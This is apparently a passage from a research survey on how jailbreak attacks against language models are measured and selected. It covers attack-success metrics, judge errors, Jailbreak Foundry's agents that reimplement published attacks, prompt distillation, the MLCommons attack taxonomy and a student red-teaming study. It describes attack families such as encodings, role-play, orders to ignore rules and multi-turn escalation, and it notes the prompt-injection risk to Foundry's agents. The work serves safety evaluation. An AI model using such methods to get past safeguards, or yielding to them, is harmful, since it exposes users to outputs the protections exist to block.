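The near-chance accuracy, though, comes from human labels on only those responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, a sample that leaves out most of the obvious refusals any judge would get right. Xu and colleagues tested judges on a different sample. Their best judge, which has several language models examine each answer, produced an ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. The near-chance result matters most for searches that stop at the first flagged answer, because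 all their reported successes are flagged answers.

### Noise in the other stages

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes further sources of error in the rest of the evaluation, including the small number of requests. Common datasets have 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. So if two papers report success rates of 45% and 55% on samples of that size, the difference may be due to chance.

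Small implementation details also change the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran the same string search on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, character filter and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. In another test, on an older Llama model, the ASR fell by 28% because of mishandled invisible space characters, which would be very hard to notice in the printed output.

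Papers also tend to report each attack at a single attempt budget, usually the one that gives the highest ASR the researchers have the compute to reach. Beyer and colleagues found that the string search could achieve a substantial ASR with far fewer steps than its default number, which makes it look slow and compute-intensive. They recommend comparing attacks at equal compute or at equal ASR.

Finally, Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million responses. The ASRs differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the order of two attacks could reverse just because their papers used different judges. They suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, which takes little work compared with running the attacks.

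### Scoring attacks on several dimensions

A more accurate ASR would still leave out how much an attack costs and whether it works on other models. Xu and colleagues propose a framework called Security Cube, which scores attacks on five dimensions:

- success, measured by the ASR
- stability, or how consistent the results are over repeated runs
- transferability, which includes how well prompts made for one model work on another
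- overhead, in tokens and time
- depth of disruption, or how far successful and failed prompts differ in the model's internal activity.

Four of the attacks with the highest average ASRs have very different profiles:

| Attack class | Average ASR, ten models | ASR on models the prompts weren't made for | Instability (0 is best) | Tokens per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in an innocent task | 66.6% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 5,700 |
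| Conversation over several turns | 61.4% | 30.6% | 0.15 | 81,800 |
| Search guided by word probabilities | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.03 | 444,000 |
| Request recast as code | 54.6% | 18.0% | 0.06 | 890 |

The code attack ranks fourth on average attack success rate, but a team could run it about 500 times for the price of one probability-guided search. A team with a tight budget would probably start with the code attack, while a team that wanted prompts it could reuse on other models might prefer the search.

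An attack's average success rate can also be far from its rate on any single model. The probability-guided search averaged 57.7%, but it succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Xu and colleagues include an index of how concentrated an attack's success is on a few models, but it hardly separates the 13 attacks, which all scored between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale that runs from 0.10 to 1 for ten models.

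The stability score has a more serious flaw. The published values appear to measure how much outcomes vary across ten attempts at the same question, so an attack that fails all ten times gets a perfect score of zero. An attack that scrambles the text at random had an average ASR of 18%, yet it scored as far more stable than the task-hiding attack. The score is useful only alongside the ASR for the same questions.

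Depth of disruption may help researchers build detectors, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals. It also doesn't measure whether the answers were harmful. Security Cube gives no rule for combining the dimensions, so the team still has to decide how to weigh success against cost.

### What a report has to state

Before a red team can use a published ASR to choose attacks, the report needs to give:

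- the exact target, with its version, system prompt and filters
- the requests, how the researchers selected them, and which rule a helpful answer would break
- the number of tries, whether they stopped at the first success, and whether the ASR counts any success, every try or the single best prompt for all requests
- the judge, with its error rates for each attack and target
- the result of sending the plain requests the same number of times
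- the cost of the attack and the uncertainty in the ASR.

Reporting the number of successes and tries for each request would be better still, since a team could then estimate the ASR for its own attempt budget. Few papers make this easy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the released code often leaves out the calculation. Promptfoo, which turns published attacks into features of its product, says it regularly has to reconstruct undisclosed details to reproduce an ASR. Standardised reruns of published attacks avoid some of these problems because one team controls the target, requests, attempt budget and judge.

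Rough rankings can be useful within a single setup of that kind. Beyer and colleagues concede that even a small dataset can reveal a large effect, and that machine learning has advanced rapidly in other areas despite flawed metrics. In Xu and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the task-hiding attack had an ASR of 79.5%, three others had between 35% and 43%, and four had 5% or less. Sampling error and a moderately biased judge could easily reorder the middle three, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom. A team testing that model could reasonably try the task-hiding attack first and treat the middle three as tied. It would have much less reason to use the same order on another model. Experiments are needed to show whether past ASRs are a good guide to ordering a whole library.

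## Turning new papers into runnable tests

A benchmark leaves out every jailbreak published after its makers stop adding attacks. Fang and colleagues say new attacks take weeks or months to reach test suites because engineers normally have to rebuild and check each one by hand, though they don't measure the delay. In their system, Jailbreak Foundry, AI agents write the code in about half an hour per attack. Fang and colleagues published the paper in February 2026 and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

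Running an attack's original code is simpler than reimplementing the attack, but often no code is public. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models from November 2022 to November 2024. Only 44% of the 382 non-benchmark papers had public code. Chu and colleagues also tried to run the code of 31 benchmarks, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging, and only 39% had code that worked without modification. Even working code usually has its own judge, settings and log format, so two attacks run from their original code don't give comparable attack success rates.

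### How Jailbreak Foundry builds an attack

Foundry includes a shared code library that handles the tasks most attacks have in common, such as sending prompts to a model, retrying failed requests, reading replies and recording costs. The library also defines a standard form for attacks, so one program can run them all and a new attack needs only the code for its own method. Fang and colleagues compared their versions with 19 sets of original code and found that theirs had 58% fewer lines in total.

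They also report that the library makes up 82.5% of the average attack's code. This figure is less informative because they count all 2,014 lines of the library as part of every attack, so a longer library would have given a higher percentage.

Three agents write the code for a new attack:

- The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification with the steps, their order, the prompt templates and the default settings. If the inventors released code, the planner uses it to fill in details that the paper leaves out.
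- The coder writes a program from the specification and corrects it until it runs.
- The auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and lists anything missing or different.

The coder then revises the program and the auditor checks it again until the auditor finds no important differences. If the loop reaches a fixed limit first, the program goes forward without the auditor's approval. In the main experiments, the planning agent used a Google model, the coder an Anthropic model and the auditor an OpenAI model.

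The auditor treats the planner's specification as the main authority, so it can miss the planner's mistakes. Fang and colleagues tested how much each role matters on three attacks. When they gave the planner a different model, Kimi K2.5, the ASR of one complicated conversation attack fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94%, so a bad specification was much worse than none. Changing the coder's or auditor's model moved the ASRs by less than nine points. These were single runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

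Finally, Foundry runs the new program under the conditions in the paper, with the same requests, target, settings and, where possible, judge. It then calculates:

deviation = reproduced ASR − reported ASR

If the reproduced ASR is more than ten percentage points too low, another agent looks for the cause and tries once to repair the program. Foundry keeps the repaired version if its ASR is at least as high as before. Foundry never repairs a program because its ASR is too high.

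### How closely the copies match the papers

Fang and colleagues used Foundry to reproduce 30 attacks. Writing and checking the code took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes, not including the final comparison with the reported ASR. Iyer and colleagues counted 357 attacks that papers presented as new between January and early April 2026. At Foundry's average speed, one copy running continuously could write code for all of them in about a week, if it could handle every type. Running the attacks would then be a much bigger job than implementing them.

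The mean deviation was +0.26 percentage points, which suggests that Foundry doesn't make attacks much stronger or weaker overall. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in a mean, as they did for Wu and colleagues' six copies, and a team that runs one of these attacks needs to know how far off that copy is likely to be. The mean absolute deviation, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points, or 5.9 if calculated directly from the published ASRs. Individual deviations ranged from −16 to +20 points.

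| Reproduced ASR compared with the paper | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| Between 5 and 10 points off | 6 |
| More than 10 points too low | 2 |
| More than 10 points too high | 4 |

One copy in five was therefore off by more than ten points. The near-zero mean also depends partly on the repairs, which raise low ASRs but don't lower high ones. Repairs on six attacks reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the overall mean would have been about −1.5.

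Even a perfect copy of an attack would rarely match the reported ASR exactly. If the attack's true success rate is 80%, ASRs from two separate samples of 100 requests will differ by about 4.5 points on average. Chance could therefore explain many of the smaller deviations, but it is much less likely to explain those of 16 or 20 points.

A matching ASR doesn't prove the program follows the paper, because a wrong program can reach the right ASR by accident. Fang and colleagues therefore compared four copies with the original code by hand, using eight criteria such as the order of the steps and the rule for stopping. All four passed, including one whose ASR was 13.5 points too high. For the attack whose ASR was 16 points too low, they concluded that the main logic was correct and that the shortfall probably came from details such as message formatting and reply length limits.

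The copy whose ASR was 20 points too high retried more reliably than the original, which made it a stronger version of the attack. A red team looking for failures might prefer it, but its ASR is weaker evidence of how well the published method works.

### With and without the inventors' code

Usable code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks. To measure how much it helped, Fang and colleagues reproduced five of these attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code, about ten points below the 77.0% in the original papers, and 86.3% with it, about nine points above.

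The benefit was small for simple attacks. A method that puts the request into a fixed template gained 5.3 points, while the conversation attack above gained 48.6. Complicated attacks have more settings and retry rules that a paper may not mention. The average gain probably overstates the usual benefit, because Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks for their unusually high reproduced ASRs.

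The reproduced ASRs of the eight attacks without usable code were 4.5 points too low on average, while those of the other 22 were 2.0 points too high. The mean absolute deviation was similar, at 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it. Having code seems to have raised the reproduced ASRs more than it improved their accuracy, although the two groups contain different attacks and aren't directly comparable.

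For a safety test, making the copy of an attack too weak is usually the worse error, because a bug that stops the attack from working lowers the ASR just as a resistant model would. Without the code, the copy of the conversation attack would still have had an ASR of about 51% on GPT-4o, enough to reveal a serious problem. On a more resistant model, the same faulty copy might have found nothing.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

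Fang and colleagues next ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. They classify each attack by its carrier and its search strategy, the division introduced earlier. There are five types of carrier:

- reframing, which rewords the request in ordinary language, for example by changing the tense
- context, which puts the request inside a story, role or document
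- formal, which expresses it as code, a database query or an equation
- obfuscation, which encodes or scrambles it so that the model has to recover the meaning
- mixed, which selects or combines several of these.

Combined with four search strategies, they give 20 possible classes:

| Search strategy | Reframing | Context | Formal | Obfuscation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
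| Many candidates, keep the best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Internal rules, no feedback from the target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Revision based on the target's replies | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight classes are empty, and the 30 attacks include four pairs of variants from the same papers. Formal carriers had the highest average attack success rate, at 66.0%, compared with 39.3% for reframing. But only three attacks have formal carriers, and each uses a single prompt, so we can't tell from the grid whether a formal carrier would also do well with another kind of search.

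The results varied enormously between models:

| Target | Mean ASR | Lowest | Highest | Attacks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

Almost any attack would have shown that GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the three, was vulnerable. On GPT-5.1, a team that picked one attack at random would have had a 20% chance of seeing no successes. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the chance would have been 50%. Even a team that picked ten of the 30 attacks at random would have had a two-in-three chance of leaving out the one with an ASR of 82%.

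Averages can mislead too. By mean ASR, GPT-OSS-120B looks about three times as resistant as GPT-5.1, but the best attack on each worked on most requests. The highest ASR is a better measure of security because an attacker can keep trying attacks until one works. The mean also depends on which attacks researchers published. If the grid had included ten more attacks that always failed on GPT-5.1, that model's mean ASR would have fallen from 29.5% to 22.1% with no change in the model.

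Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but diverse set of attacks. Their classification can help a team avoid running ten attacks of the same kind, but one attack per class wouldn't be enough, because attacks in the same class don't necessarily break the same models. For example, two attacks in the same class, which both use obfuscation and generate many candidates, had ASRs of 82% and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B.

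Group averages can also depend on very few attacks. On GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many candidates averaged an ASR of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that revise the prompt based on the target's replies. Fang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the better strategy depends on the target. But the first group has only five attacks, and two of them are variants of one method, with ASRs of 90% and 94%. The other three averaged 23.5%, slightly less than the second group. A red team would learn more from the two successful variants than from the ranking of strategies.

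Each attack in the grid kept the settings from its own paper, so the number of attempts allowed varies between attacks. Two of the attacks with high ASRs used far more tokens per request than others with nearly the same ASR. The grid makes attacks easier to compare than published ASRs do, but it doesn't show which would find the most failures on the same token budget. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) addresses this by testing ways to order a fixed library of attacks.

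### Keeping a small set of prompts

Faster implementation gives a red team more attacks to run, and many of them need a new search for every model. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose doing the expensive searches once, keeping the most effective prompts, and sending the same prompts to every later model. The team, from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, built its test sets in four steps:

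1. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. They ran existing attacks on four small open-weight models, called development models, and collected the resulting prompts in a large pool.
3. They counted how many of the development models each prompt jailbroke.
4. They used these counts to select 500 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues made one set for single messages and another for conversations, using four attacks for each. The searches can be very slow. For one attack, even half of the original search schedule would have taken more than a week on a powerful graphics processor, so they shortened it. Once a set exists, testing another model only requires running 500 prompts and judging the answers.

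They compared random selection with three other rules. "Rank by success" takes the 500 prompts that jailbreak the most development models. "Best per request" goes through the requests in turn, each time adding the prompt that jailbreaks the most development models not already broken on that request. The third rule combines these by taking the best prompt for every request, then filling the remaining places by overall rank.

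The table shows single-message results on ten models not used to build the set. "Requests broken" is the share of the 200 requests for which at least one prompt worked, averaged over the models. "Model pairs separated" is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for ASR don't overlap.

| Selection rule | Mean ASR | Requests included | Requests broken | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
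| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| Best per request | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

Ranking by success raised the ASR by almost 29 points over random selection but found failures on about the same share of requests. It selected no prompts for 45 of the 200 requests and several for easier ones. A red team that wants to know which kinds of harmful help a model will give would do better with "best per request", despite its lower ASR.

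Randomly selected prompts distinguished models best. If nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the attack success rates are all high and hard to tell apart, so the best set for finding failures may not be the best for comparing models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the "rank by success" set on 13 models, including larger and newer relatives of the development models, models from other companies, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The ASR was above 60% on every model and exceeded the development models' average on ten of the 13. Prompts selected on small, cheap models therefore transferred to many larger ones.

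The prompts transferred much less well to a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. This model was one of the ten in the main comparison, but it isn't among the 13. Its ASR was only 7.0%. The model may really have been resistant, or prompts selected on ordinary models may have been the wrong ones for it. Testing a fixed set of prompts can't show which, because a real attacker would change the prompts after seeing them fail.

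The choice of development models made little difference. Zhang and colleagues removed the Llama models from development, built a new prompt set and tested it on two other Llama models, then did the same with Gemma. None of the four attack success rates changed by more than 1.6 points. They also built a set with none of the original prompts, and only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that a team can replace the prompts, for example because developers have trained on them, and still get a similar ranking.

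But all of these versions favour prompts that work on several models at once, so they would probably discard an attack that breaks only one unusual model. That matters because a model can resist most attacks and still fail badly on one, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the Foundry results. Zhang and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace red teaming. A team could use it for a quick first test, then spend the rest of its budget on searches aimed at the particular model.

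They also expect adding new attacks to be straightforward, because a benchmark developer can use the code that inventors release. The figures from Chu and colleagues suggest that suitable code will often be missing or broken. The two systems would therefore work well together, because Foundry could implement new attacks and the other could reduce their output to a manageable number of prompts.

### Missing attacks, older models and misuse

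Neither system covers every kind of jailbreak. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and only text-based attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues used English requests and attacks that produce readable prompts, which excludes attacks that search for strings of apparently random characters.

Foundry also can't change its own library, so an engineer still has to extend it by hand when a new attack doesn't fit the standard form. The delay is therefore likely to remain longest for the most unusual attacks, which existing tests are also least likely to cover.

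Fang and colleagues describe a continually updated version of Foundry as future work, but their public software package already includes a program that searches for recent jailbreak papers, selects suitable attacks, implements them and reports their ASRs. Because the program takes its instructions from documents written by strangers, a malicious author could hide a prompt injection in a paper or its code to influence the agents. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Foundry needs stronger protection against this.

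The models in both studies are now old. Fang and colleagues' newest target was GPT-5.1, from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' targets date from early 2025 or before. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, while two other leading models were much cheaper to break. The attack success rates in the Foundry grid are no guide to current models. The grid's evidence that one attack can succeed where most others fail is probably more durable, though attacks on the best-protected models may now fail so often that a similar grid would be mostly zeros.

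Automated reproduction can help attackers as well as evaluators. Anyone can download Foundry's package, and its licence allows almost any use. Fang and colleagues told the ICML audience that they "do not publish operational attack recipes", which is hard to reconcile with a public package that runs 30 attacks. They acknowledge the risk of misuse and ask people to use the system responsibly, but asking won't stop someone who intends harm.

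The 30 attacks may add only modest risk, since all of them were already public and 22 had usable code. The risk is greater for papers without code, because Foundry removes work that might have discouraged an unskilled attacker. But withholding Foundry would give only limited protection, because general coding agents can do much of the same work. When Fang and colleagues removed the planner, the three test attacks still succeeded 58% to 94% of the time.

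Selection gives attackers a short list of the prompts that work on the most models, which is useful to them even if the attacks are already public. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that their method poses no significant ethical risk because it uses only public attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* criticises *Jailbreak Distillation* for renewing its prompts without weighing the risks of releasing them. The MLCommons paper recommends publishing methods and overall results while keeping exact prompts, templates and automation code for authorised reviewers. Withholding these also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test. But most outside researchers then can't check whether the attacks work as intended, and such checks matter because one in five of Foundry's copies had an ASR more than ten points from the published figure.

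## The MLCommons benchmark and selection by taxonomy

Unlike *Jailbreak Distillation*, which keeps prompts that worked on other models, the industry consortium MLCommons picks attacks that work in different ways. Its researchers sort jailbreaks into a taxonomy, a tree of types and subtypes, and take attacks from every main branch. They adopted this rule because results from the first version of their benchmark, in October 2025, depended heavily on which attacks they had picked.

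### Version 0.5 and the resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe this first version, numbered 0.5. They took 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons's existing safety test and sent them to each model unchanged. They then applied 19 attacks to every request and sent the results to the same models. One judge marked both sets of responses as safe or unsafe, which gave each model a resilience gap:

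resilience gap = % safe without attack − % safe under attack

A model whose safe responses fall from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5. The second model has the smaller gap but is much less safe in both conditions, so the gap is useful only alongside the two scores.

Across 39 open-weight text models, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on MLCommons's five-grade scale.

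The attacks varied widely in effect. All but the weakest cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, yet all but the strongest raised at least one other model's score, perhaps because the altered request confused that model. Every attack had equal weight, so adding weak attacks would have shrunk the gap, just as it would have lowered the averages in the Jailbreak Foundry grid. Goel and colleagues concluded that the results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics". Their set contained only templates and encodings, and no attacks that search for a working prompt.

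MLCommons also reported that the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of safe ones as unsafe. All requests were in English, and every attack was a single message. The team skipped any models that failed to run so that it could test as many as possible. MLCommons warned that the judge's errors made the results unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, and it did not publish the models' names.

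### Explaining the choice to an auditor

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot resisted 95% of jailbreaks. An auditor might ask why the company ran those attacks and not others. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the company can't answer without a classification of the attacks it could have run. Without one, the auditor can't check whether the test represents the possible attacks or only the ones the engineers had heard of. Well-known role-play prompts tend to crowd out less visible methods. If next year's score is 98%, the model may have improved or the company may have picked easier attacks.

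Maple and colleagues' paper is version 0.7 of the benchmark, from February 2026. It has no scores, and MLCommons stresses that it isn't a benchmark release. The team held results back because it hadn't yet measured how the judge's errors varied between types of attack. The paper instead sets out a taxonomy and six requirements that it should meet:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
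| Include only attacks made through a single prompt | A failure could come from the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software |
| Group attacks by how they work, not by the harm they cause | Very different attacks share a label, so nobody can tell which defence failed |
| Put each prompt on exactly one leaf, the lowest level of the tree | Double counting inflates coverage |
| Use one rule to divide each branch | New attacks fit in several places |
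| Define each type by prompts that someone can run | A category is too abstract to test |
| Include all the major families of attack | The test contains mostly role-play and misses other serious weaknesses |

Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier classifications against these six requirements and found that none met more than three, while their own met all six. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark. Some of the earlier classifications serve other purposes, such as explaining risks to managers.

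To build the tree, they searched papers and practitioners' collections from 2015 to 2025, placed each attack in a draft, and revised the draft until every attack had one place. The result has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves:

| Family | Categories |
|---|---|
| Perturbation: changes the wording but keeps the meaning | Edits made by hand for one request; edits designed for reuse on many requests |
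| Encoding abuse: changes how the text is represented | Encodings and Unicode tricks; wrappers such as structured data formats |
| Overt carriers: openly tries to replace the model's rules | Direct orders to ignore the rules; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering: arranges the parts of the prompt to mislead | Deceptive context; fragments for the model to assemble |

They also sort mechanisms into tiers. Tier 1 mechanisms count towards MLCommons's published results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion. For Tier 1, they look for evidence in papers and practitioners' reports, a spread across the families, and attacks that they can implement well. These criteria can make the test less demanding, because developers may have already trained their models to resist attacks that are well documented and easy to implement.

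Limiting the test to single messages is the most questionable of these decisions. Maple and colleagues defend it by arguing that conversations are harder to label and control, because the attacker reacts to each reply. But *proprietary problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. A company whose chatbot holds conversations therefore can't rely on a single-message score. Maple and colleagues also exclude attacks in other languages, although their sixth requirement for a taxonomy mentions translation.

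### Placing a prompt in the tree

Changing the harmless question "How do I bake bread?" to "How do I b.a.k.e bread?" alters only its surface, not its meaning, so the new prompt belongs to the perturbation family. Someone made the edit by hand for this one request, which puts it in the first of that family's two categories. The edit changes characters rather than words, so it belongs to the leaf that Maple and colleagues call "character-level micro edits".

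Rewording the question as "What's the way to make a loaf?" would move it to the neighbouring leaf, which covers local paraphrases. Writing the original question in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, would move it to the encoding family.

Some boundaries are less clear. If a program had found the same rewording while looking for edits that work on many requests, the prompt would belong to the category for reusable edits. Two identical prompts could therefore belong to different leaves because of where they came from, even though Maple and colleagues say that placement depends only on what is observable in the prompt. The taxonomy also splits up Unicode characters, counting letters that look like other letters as perturbation and invisible characters as encoding abuse. These cases matter less to MLCommons, which classifies documented attacks, than they would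 to someone labelling prompts from a chatbot's logs.

Combined attacks are harder to classify. A prompt might put dots between letters and also place the request inside a story. Maple and colleagues classify such a prompt by its dominant mechanism, or leave it out until a later version if none clearly dominates. Xu and colleagues also classify by dominant mechanism, but they use seven quite different types, including one for attacks that rely on a second language model.

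The rule prevents double counting, but it leaves out some prompts that a capable attacker would try. A model could pass a test of every leaf in the taxonomy and still fail when an attacker combines two mechanisms. FAR.AI's evaluators, however, deliberately sample combinations.

### Version 1.0

MLCommons first used the taxonomy to select attacks in version 1.0, released in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports results for eight open-weight models. The small models, with up to 31 billion parameters, are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. MLCommons had picked ten of the most downloaded models that met its conditions, with at most one per company in each size group, but two became unavailable during the work.

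The team chose 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm and implemented 12 attacks, covering at least one leaf in each of the eight categories. Since every attack belongs to one leaf, the test includes at most 12 of the 17 leaves. MLCommons then dropped its only attack from the deceptive-context category because the judge couldn't assess the responses properly. The published results therefore omit that category and cover 11 attacks. They include about 23,000 attacked responses, compared with 1.6 billion tests in the earlier worked example.

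A single attack may also represent its leaf badly, since attacks of the same class can have very different ASRs, as they did in the Jailbreak Foundry grid. MLCommons reduced this risk by trying several settings of each attack on about 15 other requests and keeping the most successful one. However, it tuned the settings on only three models, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, is also among the eight it tested. MLCommons acknowledges that this may have inflated Qwen's resilience gap.

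The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three small models, which implies that it averaged about zero for the five larger ones.

Three of the larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or given encoded answers that the judge couldn't read. MLCommons can't yet tell which of these happened. A model that didn't understand the requests could become easier to jailbreak as its abilities improved.

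The average gap was much smaller than the 19.8 points in version 0.5, but that doesn't mean models have become safer, because MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions. The taxonomy should eventually make comparisons over time easier, but only if the other parts of the test also stay fairly constant.

Success rates varied widely between categories. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers 32.8%. The rates for encodings, direct orders and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. A team that tested only those four categories might have concluded that jailbreaks hardly affect these models. This is a good reason to spread tests across the taxonomy when nobody knows in advance which categories will work.

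The overall average still depends on how many attacks come from each branch of the taxonomy. A taxonomy can justify including each kind of attack, but not how much weight each should get, so the results by category are more useful than the average.

The kind of harm matters too:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
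| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The gap was largest for the requests that models most reliably refused without a jailbreak. A team that skipped violent crime because its model did well on the ordinary safety test would have missed the largest increase. The samples are small, though. The 1.56% is three unsafe responses out of 192.

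The judge's errors are a further source of doubt. On 859 responses that people had also labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It marked only 18.65% as unsafe under attack, so it must have flagged safe responses less often there, but nobody knows how much less. A somewhat higher rate of false alarms on attacked responses could explain much of the 7.57-point average gap, but is less likely to explain the 21-point gap on the small models.

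### Published attacks and a secret selection

MLCommons takes its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invents none. This gives an auditor evidence that people outside the benchmark know and use each method. But developers can read the same sources and train their models against the attacks, so a good score shows resistance to known attacks but is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Maple and colleagues partly address the delay in adding new attacks by admitting those that attract wide attention before a paper appears. This helps most with famous attacks, which their taxonomy was meant to keep from dominating the test.

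*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* draws on public sources but keeps its selection of attacks secret. It reports results by category and withholds the attacks' names, the altered prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration. Keeping the attacks secret matters more here because the benchmark takes its plain requests from a public set, which developers may already have used in training.

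But outsiders can't tell, for example, whether encoding attacks rarely succeeded because the models are resistant or because MLCommons implemented the attacks badly. The team says it sometimes couldn't reproduce published attack success rates. MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to the details, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code, though a review by someone outside the consortium would be stronger evidence.

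Secrecy also means that only an auditor with access can learn why MLCommons chose each attack, while everyone else can learn only why it chose the categories. MLCommons withholds each model's results by category until it can give reliable margins of error. Without those results, outsiders can't test whether different categories work against different models, which is the main reason to expect a varied selection to find more failures than a narrow one.

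### Selecting by frequency, success or difference

A team could instead choose the attacks that people use most or the ones that succeed most often. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reports data on both. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They had nine tasks, such as getting the model to give harmful information or reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded.

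Giarrusso and colleagues labelled each dialogue by hand using seven families of technique. A dialogue could have several labels, so the family counts, which total 2,296, can include the same dialogue more than once. The last column below shows how a team would divide 70 tests if it matched how often the students used each family. An equal split would be ten tests per family.

| Family | Dialogues | Success rate | Share of 70 tests by frequency |
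|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% | 21 |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% | 19 |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% | 9 |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% | 8 |
| Planting misleading material in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% | 6 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% | 4 |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% | 3 |

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues, but planting misleading material had the highest success rate of the seven families. Choosing tests by frequency would give that family only six tests, fewer than an equal division would. Choosing by success rate would favour it but might drop encoding altogether. A team looking for varied weaknesses would have reason to keep encoding, because it could be the only family that gets past a particular filter.

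The differences in success are too small to support a firm ranking. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 23% for the highest family and about 6% to 15% for the lowest, so the two overlap slightly. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Getting the model to break an arbitrary rule had a 48% success rate, which would raise the average for any technique that students happened to use on that task. The frequencies come from students with two hours and one weak model, and criminals with more time might use the techniques at quite different rates.

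MLCommons's single-message rule excludes one technique from the most successful family, which introduces harmful material gradually over several messages. Used alone, this technique succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues. When students used two particular goal-conflict techniques together, they succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%), compared with 11.9% for the goal-conflict family as a whole. Twenty dialogues are few, but Giarrusso and colleagues could find this combination because they recorded every technique in each dialogue, whereas a single label per dialogue would have hidden it.

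When an attack has multiple labels, it is harder to tell which technique made it succeed, so the single-leaf rule is still useful for controlled tests. A red team could use one label to balance its selection and keep the others for analysing the results.

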